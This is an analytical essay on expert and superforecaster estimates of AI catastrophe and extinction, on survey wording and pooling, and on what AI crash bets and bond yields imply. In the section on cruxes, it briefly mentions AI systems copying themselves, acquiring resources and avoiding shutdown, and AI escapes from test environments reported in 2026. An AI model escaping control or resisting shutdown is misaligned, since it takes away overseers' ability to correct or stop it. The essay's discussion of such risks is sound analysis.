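|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

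Both the specialists and the superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. They disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but proportionally the gaps were similar. The specialists' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear and biological threats. So part of the gap comes from differences in how dangerous people think the world is in general.

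The medians also suggest that superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and roughly agreed on how likely one would be to cause extinction. The median probability of a catastrophe was 2.1% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, almost six times as high. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone, which is 18% (0.38 / 2.1) for superforecasters and 25% (3 / 12) for AI experts.

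Participants made these forecasts in 2022 and stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even since 2025, the superforecasters in LEAP have raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. In LEAP's Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked again about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, but its main questions did not include extinction. Superforecasters in that wave were more worried than experts about smaller disasters caused by AI, so a forecaster can apparently think extinction unlikely and still give a high probability to serious harm.

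### Why four months of debate changed few minds

Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views. In comments under the institute's announcement, several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Teams had a dozen or so members, mostly under anonymous usernames, and many of the notes were hasty. Another participant wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements that were hard to work through in comment threads.

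Experts were also more likely to drop out than superforecasters (about 51% compared with 19%). Those who stayed may have been unusually committed to their views or unusually open to strange ideas. The institute had recruited heavily from effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts' 3% estimate is therefore not the view of a typical AI scientist.

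People who weigh evidence carefully should agree more as they share it. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may instead look for evidence that supports what they already think, because nobody faces the embarrassment of being proved wrong on questions that will not resolve for decades. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

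This last finding makes another result harder to interpret. The people best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may be because better judges see less danger, or because people with minority views are bad at guessing what the majority thinks. The second explanation would give no evidence about who is right.

The most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well about 45 shorter-range indicators, so near-term events could not settle their disagreement about extinction either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer one group's estimate of extinction over the other's.

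Some readers of the XPT thought superforecasters were the wrong benchmark. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that several forecasters with outstanding records, including the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster does. The commenter conceded that the sample was tiny and that many of these forecasters belong to the same community.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

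If the XPT's format was the problem, a smaller and more intensive discussion should have done better. The institute tried one in April and May 2023, with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts on AI or existential risk. The institute chose them because they disagreed, so their answers do not represent their professions.

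The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group's median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. The report defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a world in which AI ruled over a large and comfortable human population would not have counted.

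The two groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent organisation such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' answers implied that learning the outcome would narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

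The figure is so small partly because people cannot, without contradicting themselves, expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. A concerned participant might give catastrophe a 20% chance and "yes" on the crux a 40% chance. If "yes" would raise the estimate to 26%, then "no" must lower it to 16%, because 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. The gap can narrow on average only if each side expects the evidence to surprise the other. The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are relevant to this crux but do not settle it, because escaping a test is much easier than surviving outside it while people try to shut the system down.

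By the end, neither group had moved substantially towards the other, even though the participants had engaged with and understood each other's arguments. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents this result as a limit of this kind of collaboration. The two groups' expectations for the next few years were again fairly similar.

The two groups disagreed about the longer run. The sceptics thought AI would take a long time to become powerful enough to displace humanity, and that people would respond to problems as they arose. They also assumed that dramatic predictions usually fail, so they wanted strong evidence before giving one a high probability. The concerned participants thought building something more intelligent than humans was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who called it safe. Evidence about next year's AI models has little effect on this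 disagreement over the burden of proof.

The groups were much closer when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. This question also includes outcomes less severe than existential catastrophe, so the figures are not directly comparable with the forecasts for catastrophe. Still, many people whom the institute classed as sceptics thought AI might well turn out terribly for humanity, but later or less completely than the concerned group feared.

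### What AI researchers answer

Tournaments attract people who like forecasting. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has instead surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences and in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, final version 2025) reports the results of its October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 of them took part.

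About 68% of the researchers thought that AI better than humans at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways, which its *FAQ* on the survey's methods also discusses. Different random groups of researchers answered the last three questions in the table.

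| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 19% |

The figure in the last row should not be higher than the one in the second. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps respondents found the outcome easier to imagine because the wording suggested a particular story. The jump from 5% to 10% may also exaggerate the difference in opinion, because most people answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

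These figures all cover other outcomes as well as extinction, which is one reason they are higher than the XPT's. The popular summary that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity leaves out the other outcomes in the question.

The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was also 5% in 2022. Over the following year, the date by which the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. If they had based their risk estimates on the time left to prepare, those estimates should have risen. Many of them may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

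Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted responded. A commenter on a post by AI Impacts objected that people who are unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey. If the 15% who answered gave extinction an average probability of 16%, and the others would have given it 2%, the average for everyone would be 0.15 × 16 + 0.85 × 2, or about 4%. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but they couldn't check whether respondents and non-respondents had different opinions about extinction.

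Others object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part in the survey because he disliked how AI Impacts framed the questions. Asking for the probability of extinction suggests that extinction is a serious possibility, and respondents may hesitate to answer zero out of politeness.

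A group at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most are not. But someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily be more worried about misinformation, which is already happening. The two results are compatible, because the open question measures what is on researchers' minds, while the AI Impacts questions ask about extinction directly.

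### How the question changes the answer

The largest reported effect of wording came from a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT. People who gave the chance of extinction as odds, in the form "1 in X", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave it as a percentage, a gap as large as that between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

People may anchor on the numbers they associate with each format. They usually use percentages for everyday uncertainties, such as the chance of rain or of winning an election, and the obvious choices are whole numbers from 1 to 99. They use "one in X" for rare events such as lottery wins and lightning strikes. Percentages could therefore push answers up, or odds could push them down. The odds version also included examples of very rare events, which may have affected answers more than the format did.

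An employee of the institute, commenting personally, thought the format mattered less to participants in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A critic replied that a much weaker effect would still change the results greatly. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI a thousandfold, from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' ten-thousandfold, from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, the gap between the groups would almost vanish. Nobody seems to have run this test on either group.

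Wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation consists of tasks. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

Forecasts also depend on which way a question is asked. Half of the researchers gave a probability for each of several years, and half gave a year for each of several probabilities. The first group thought it would take 34 years to reach a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks, and the second thought it would take 17. Since phrasing can have that large an effect, the difference between 3% and 5% on extinction doesn't mean much.

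Forecasts can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% range, compared with 16.2% and 5% among the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Most people unconcerned about AI presumably would not have attended. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the description of AI progress, which invites higher answers, and AI had advanced a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys.

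### How pooling sets the headline number

A survey organiser has to turn the answers into one number, and the mean and the median can be far apart when a few people give very high probabilities. If four researchers say 5% and a fifth says 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%, much like the figures in the second row of the AI Impacts table. In the XPT, among participants who put the chance of extinction by AI above zero, answers ranged from below one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

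Suppose one person says 0.1% and another says 20%, close to the two medians in the 2023 collaboration. The arithmetic mean is 10.05%. With only two people, so is the median. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

- 0.1% is odds of 0.001 / 0.999 ≈ 0.0010;
- 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25;
- multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.0158, which is a probability of 1.6%.

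So the same two opinions produce a headline of "10%" or "1.6%". With more people, the median becomes the most erratic of the three.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 0.1%, one at 20% | 10% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Three at 0.1%, two at 20% | 8.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Two at 0.1%, three at 20% | 12% | 20% | 2.7% |

When one of the five changes sides, the median rises 200-fold, while the arithmetic mean rises by 50% and the geometric mean of odds triples. When a panel is split into two camps, the median doesn't describe a typical member, because there isn't one, and the panel's result depends mostly on how many people the organisers recruited from each camp.

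The geometric mean of odds has a different weakness, which is that a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, regardless of the other answers. Seven people in the XPT gave that answer for extinction by AI, so anyone using this method would have to drop their answers or replace the zeros with a small number, and the choice of number would affect the result.

Analysts face similar decisions when they combine forecasts of dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that they must fit a curve to each researcher's few answers and then merge thousands of curves, and that both steps require judgement. A narrow margin of error does not remove the problem. In the XPT, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval for total extinction risk was only about twice the lower end. That interval shows how precisely the tournament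 measured the median opinion of forecasters like these, not how likely that opinion is to be right.

The best method depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they have each seen different evidence, the geometric mean of odds is often reasonable. But the two groups in the collaboration had read the same arguments for weeks and still disagreed about how the world works. A reader who thinks either group is equally likely to have the right probability should take the arithmetic mean, 10%. A reader who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right should use 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, nearly all of which comes from the one-in-ten chance that the sceptics are wrong.

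## What base rates, betting markets and interest rates imply

Past crashes, betting prices and interest rates are a check on the survey panels' expectations. Anyone can count the crashes, and the traders and lenders who set the prices and rates risk their own money.

### How often booms end in crashes

Fama doubts that anybody can predict the end of a boom, and has asked for a systematic way of identifying bubbles. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tried to supply one in *Bubbles for Fama*. They searched American share prices from 1928 to 2012 for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

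Of 40 such booms, 21 (53%) ended in a crash. An industry's chance of crashing in a randomly chosen two-year period was only 14%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles?* (2017). The risk grew with the size of the boom, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 80% for those that had beaten it by 150. In other countries, 53 of 107 booms ended in a crash.

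Selling after every boom would still not have paid. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over two years, but the other 19 gained 46%. The average return across all 40 was

(21 × −42 + 19 × 46) / 40 ≈ 0%,

which was also about what the whole market returned over the same periods. Even when a crash did come, prices first rose by another 30% on average. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999, then more than doubled before they peaked 17 months later. So Fama is right that a boom does not predict poor returns on average, but it does predict a much higher risk of a crash.

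The sample is smaller than it looks because related industries boom and crash together. Four of the 21 crashes belonged to the 1929 crash and four to the dot-com crash. All 21 fall into about eight periods, so the true crash rate could easily be a third or two-thirds.

It is also unclear whether AI shares belong in this group. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) shows the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, at 30,928 on 10 October 2026, a few days after the market peaked. The index had risen 52% from about 20,300 two years earlier, while the S&P 500 had risen 35%. It had therefore beaten the market by less than 20 percentage points, which is far too little to qualify.

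Chipmakers come much closer. Nvidia's shares rose roughly tenfold between the autumns of 2022 and 2024, which almost certainly carried American chip shares as a group past the threshold. But the two years in which a crash would count then ended by about October 2026, just as prices peaked. On a strict reading, the chip boom may therefore count as one that did not crash, because the fall that followed came too late.

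Greenwood and colleagues also found warning signs. Booms that crashed tended to have increasingly volatile prices, more sales of new shares, faster price rises towards the end and the biggest gains among the youngest companies. Sales growth did not distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that didn't, so Nvidia's record revenue is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic's sale of more than $93 billion of shares looks like a warning sign, but it came six weeks after the peak.

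A newer method gives a far higher number. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that economists at London Business School and Cambridge analysed 170 years of financial journalism and put the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026 at up to 97%. Their other statistical methods gave different estimates. The 97% also measures something different, namely how closely the signs of speculation resemble those of past bubbles, and some of the booms Greenwood and colleagues studied kept going for years.

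### What people bet on

Polymarket runs the best-known bet on an AI crash. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* reproduces the rules, under which the bubble has burst if at least three of these six things happen within 90 days of the deadline:

- Nvidia closes 50% below its record;
- a fund of semiconductor shares, SOXX, closes 40% below its record;
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro closes 50% below its record;
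- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy;
- another company acquires OpenAI;
- the rent for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, stays at or below $1 an hour for five days.

Super Micro's shares spent most of 2025 more than 50% below their 2024 record, and the rules do not make clear whether a fall from that earlier peak counts.

On 16 June, Polymarket's price implied a 20.4% probability that the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026). On 10 October it implied 6%. Most of the drop could reflect the shorter time left rather than traders' growing confidence in AI. The historical crash rate of 53% over two years, spread evenly, comes to about 3% a month, which gives 18% for the rest of the year in mid-June and 8% in October. These figures are close to Polymarket's partly by luck, though, since its test is harder to meet than a 40% fall.

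In the betting market behind the 6% figure, only 235 traders held positions in June, worth about $85,000 in total, so one person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price. 24/7 Wall St. thought the figure deserved weight because real dollars were at risk, but the amount was small.

Manifold's play-money market *AI bubble pops in 2026?* has an easier test, which either of two events would meet. One is a sustained fall of 20% within three months in the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Tesla). The other is a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 within three months that major financial media explicitly blame on an AI bubble bursting, or describe in similar terms. The probability was 25% in about March 2026.

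In late November 2025, 80 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that the bubble in the Magnificent Seven would pop before 2026, which was only five weeks away (Dumbledores_Army, 2024). A month earlier, 54% of the institutional investors in a Bank of America survey had said AI shares were in a bubble. Both groups could be right, because a bubble can last for years.

Good Judgment Open's *When will NVIDIA's quarter-over-quarter Data Center revenue decline?* (2025) covers sales, which bear more directly than share prices on whether AI is a bubble. In early 2026 the crowd gave a 66% chance that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall in at least one quarter before August 2027. A fall would be weak evidence of a bubble, since a delayed product could cause one slow quarter.

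### One sell-off under several rules

How the autumn sell-off is judged depends heavily on the rules used. The table applies four tests to it. One is the usual definition of a bear market, which Schwab's *What Is a Market Bubble?* gives as a fall of 20% from a recent peak.

| Test | What it requires | Autumn 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear market | Index falls 20% | Nasdaq fell 17.9% | No |
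| Manifold | Nasdaq-100 falls 15% and major media blame an AI bubble | Nasdaq fell 17.9%; press blamed doubts about AI profits | Probably |
| Polymarket | Three of six events | Nvidia fell 47.5%; no bankruptcy or takeover | No |
| Greenwood and colleagues | Industry falls 40% | Nvidia alone fell 47.5%, but only about 36% by the end of November | Unclear |

Manifold's rule uses the Nasdaq-100, but the 17.9% figure is for the wider Nasdaq index. The Nasdaq-100 had already lost 10% by 15 November, before the worst week of the sell-off (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket gives Bitcoin a 62% chance of falling below $60,000 by year-end*, 2026). Since the same big technology companies dominate both indexes, the Nasdaq-100's loss very probably passed 15% by 20 November.

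The Associated Press attributed the plunge mainly to worries that AI would not bring enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. The remaining doubt for whoever resolves the Manifold question is whether this counts as the press calling it a burst bubble.

Nvidia came very close to meeting Polymarket's first condition. Its shares would have met it if they had closed another 5% lower on 20 November, but the company reinstated Huang and the price jumped. A further fall would still have met only one of the three conditions. Without Nvidia, a "yes" would require at least one of a bankruptcy, a takeover of OpenAI and a collapse in chip rents. Anthropic was paying extra for computing at short notice, which suggests that H100 rents had not fallen to $1 an hour.

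So the same eight weeks probably count as a burst on Manifold and do not on Polymarket.

### What the LEAP panel expected of valuations

In the LEAP survey wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast valuations rather than a crash. The question concerned the value per employee of top AI companies, which was $14.2 million at the time. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. That is growth of 6–7% a year until 2030 and about 5% a year after that, roughly what an investor might hope for from ordinary shares.

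For the end of 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. The lower figure is 8% below the starting value, so these answers give little indication of how likely the experts thought a 40% crash was. Some panellists attributed the high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, but the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030.

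Value per employee is an awkward measure of a bubble, because a company can raise it by laying people off. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has 10,000 employees, or $10 million per employee. If its value falls by 30% and it cuts 40% of its staff, value per employee rises to $11.7 million while shareholders lose $30 billion.

### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Share prices are a poor guide to the other two expectations. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth could raise or lower their price, so the effects could cancel out. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term interest rates avoid this problem because the prospect of either outcome should raise them.

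Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people think this way, fewer will lend, and borrowers will have to offer a higher rate. In its simplest form, the argument is

r = ρ + γg + h,

where

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the yearly rate after inflation;
- ρ is impatience, or how much less people value something for each year they have to wait;
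- γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer (at 1.5, someone who becomes 1% richer values it about 1.5% less);
- g is the yearly growth of consumption per person;
- h is the chance each year that humanity dies out.

Chow and colleagues count h as part of ρ, but writing it separately makes its effect easier to see. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1.5 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4%. Growth of 10% raises it to 1 + 1.5 × 10 = 16%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one percentage point in either case, because lenders want compensation for the chance that they won't be alive to be repaid.

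The growth half of the argument has some historical support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates came before faster growth over the next ten years or more. Nobody can test the extinction half directly, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked at how people behave when their life expectancy changes. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the reasoning about individuals, though a whole economy might behave differently.

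Long-term real interest rates have been far too low for investors to be counting on explosive growth. The thirty-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said it had reached 2.75% by 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He added that this was still within the historical range and far below what it would be if investors shared the beliefs about AI that many people in San Francisco hold.

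Low rates are much weaker evidence against a modest chance of explosive growth. Suppose growth either stays at 2% for thirty years or jumps to 10% after ten years. With the numbers above, the thirty-year rate would be 4% in the slow case and would average 12% in the fast one. A dollar promised in thirty years is worth 30 cents today in the slow case and under 3 cents in the fast one. If investors give the fast case a one-in-ten chance, the promise is worth about 27 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3%, only 0.3 points above the slow case. At even odds, the rate would be about 6%.

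The formula's starting point is also wrong. It gives 4% for an ordinary economy, but the actual thirty-year rate was below zero in early 2022 and still more than a percentage point below 4% in 2026. Other values of ρ and γ would fit better, but no fixed values can explain a rise of almost three points in four years unless expectations of growth or extinction also changed enormously. Halperin thinks the rate more likely rose because central banks were fighting inflation.

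### How bonds respond to new AI models

A better test is whether yields (the returns on bonds at current prices) move when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If investors took transformative AI seriously and reasoned as Chow and colleagues describe, yields should have risen on good news about AI.

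Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. Within 15 trading days either side of those dates, drops as large as the real ones were very rare. Over 30 trading days the evidence was weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for having tested many kinds of bond.

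They then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

A formula like the one above, with γ at 2, implies that the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by 0.098 points (twice as much, because γ is 2). If those effects added up, thirty releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points. Yet yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in late 2022, so either other forces more than offset the effects, or the effects faded after the six weeks that Andrews and Farboodi measured.

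A lower risk of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, because the price of long-term ordinary bonds relative to inflation-linked ones moved around the releases. Extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone should not change their relative price.

An earlier version of the paper, which Andrews and Farboodi published in 2025, covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, so the 2025 releases provided a partial test on new data. Yields again fell around good news, though the estimate is less precise because each year has few releases. In many cases yields began to fall two or three weeks before the release. This may be because some outsiders had early access to the models, but the longer period also gives other events more time to affect yields.

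### Why good news might lower yields

One explanation is that people who buy safe bonds may not expect to share in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) cites a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which AI automates most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. People who live on wages fear losing them, so they want more safe savings, while the owners of AI get rich.

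A year earlier, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) had reached the opposite result. In that model, a household's share of the future AI workforce depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Because the same economist built reasonable models of both a surge and a collapse in rates, one can infer little from their direction alone.

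Government finances offer another explanation. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung and James Paron suggest that investors do not lower their growth forecasts when a strong model appears. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, making US government debt safer and lowering its yield. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, a bond manager, also expects AI to hold rates down for some years as public finances become safer and people save more out of caution. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around model releases, which counts a little against the public-finance explanation.

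Who owns the technology may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves, and rose around releases of open-weight ones. That would fit Maresca's idea if open models spread the gains more widely, though the pattern is hard to separate from differences in which companies released the models and when.

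Growth also need not make people value extra money less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, even rich people might save heavily to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, but extinction risk would still raise rates.

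### The rise in yields by December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.93% to 5.05%. This yield includes compensation for inflation, so it is not comparable with Halperin's 2.75%. If investors expected inflation of 2.5% a year, the real rate would be about 2.5%.

The Associated Press explained the day's rise without mentioning explosive growth. Oil had jumped 4.6% to $94.64 a barrel, which threatened to add to inflation. Reports on manufacturing and job openings were stronger than economists had expected, and many investors thought the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week.

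AI could still have helped raise yields, because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Halperin thought this borrowing was probably already pushing rates up, and mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he believed was the largest of its kind in history. Competition for loans raises rates whether or not the data centres ever make money, so high yields are as compatible with a bubble as with a transformation.

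### Would investors notice, and could they profit?

Chow and colleagues argued that low interest rates could mean either that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors are badly underestimating it. They leaned towards trusting the market, partly because a mistake of that size would leave at least $1 trillion of profit available in US government bonds alone.

Perhaps few bond traders have thought about the question. Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, a LessWrong version of the argument, disagreed about what that would mean. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what people can know.) One commenter suggested that traders might ignore transformative AI because they see no practical way to make money from it. Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest that at least some investors pay attention to AI, but not that they have worked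 out its consequences decades ahead.

Such a forecast is hard to trade on. A trader who expects explosive growth in fifteen years can bet against long-term bonds, but may lose money for a decade first, and few employers would wait that long. Any profit would also be least useful when it arrived, because everyone would already be rich.

Betting on extinction is harder still, because the bet pays off only if other investors become frightened and rates rise while there is still time to spend the winnings. A person could instead borrow now and spend the money, but banks charge individuals much more than the government pays, and the debt remains if the world does not end. Other people may plan only for futures in which they survive, since savings can't help them otherwise. If most people did that, h would disappear from the formula.

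The probabilities most forecasters give are too low to move interest rates much, even if investors are attentive and could profit. The AI experts in the XPT gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years from 2022, that risk adds about 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate, about a third of the ten-year yield's move on 1 December alone.

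## Whose forecasts about AI have been right so far

It is too early to judge forecasts for 2100, but the dates of many shorter-range forecasts about AI have passed. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. Those who expected AI to have put large numbers of people out of work by now overestimated its effect on jobs so far.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 XPT questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But superforecasters did worse on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

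| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

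All four results happened, which favours anyone who expects a lot of progress. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI.

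Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which did not happen. The result still fits the argument in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but progress over many years is often surprisingly regular.

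The experts' advantage on AI may not be reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Professional forecasters expected the best AI to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. In Steinhardt's next contest, forecasters again predicted too little progress, and AI experts predicted even less.

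### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The 421 people scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* did much better. They answered an online survey around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the end-of-year score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with checkable answers, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly exact for a test of machine-learning research, but 7 points too high for a test of fixing software and 20 points too low for a test of hacking.

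The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because even tripling the correct figure gives just $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

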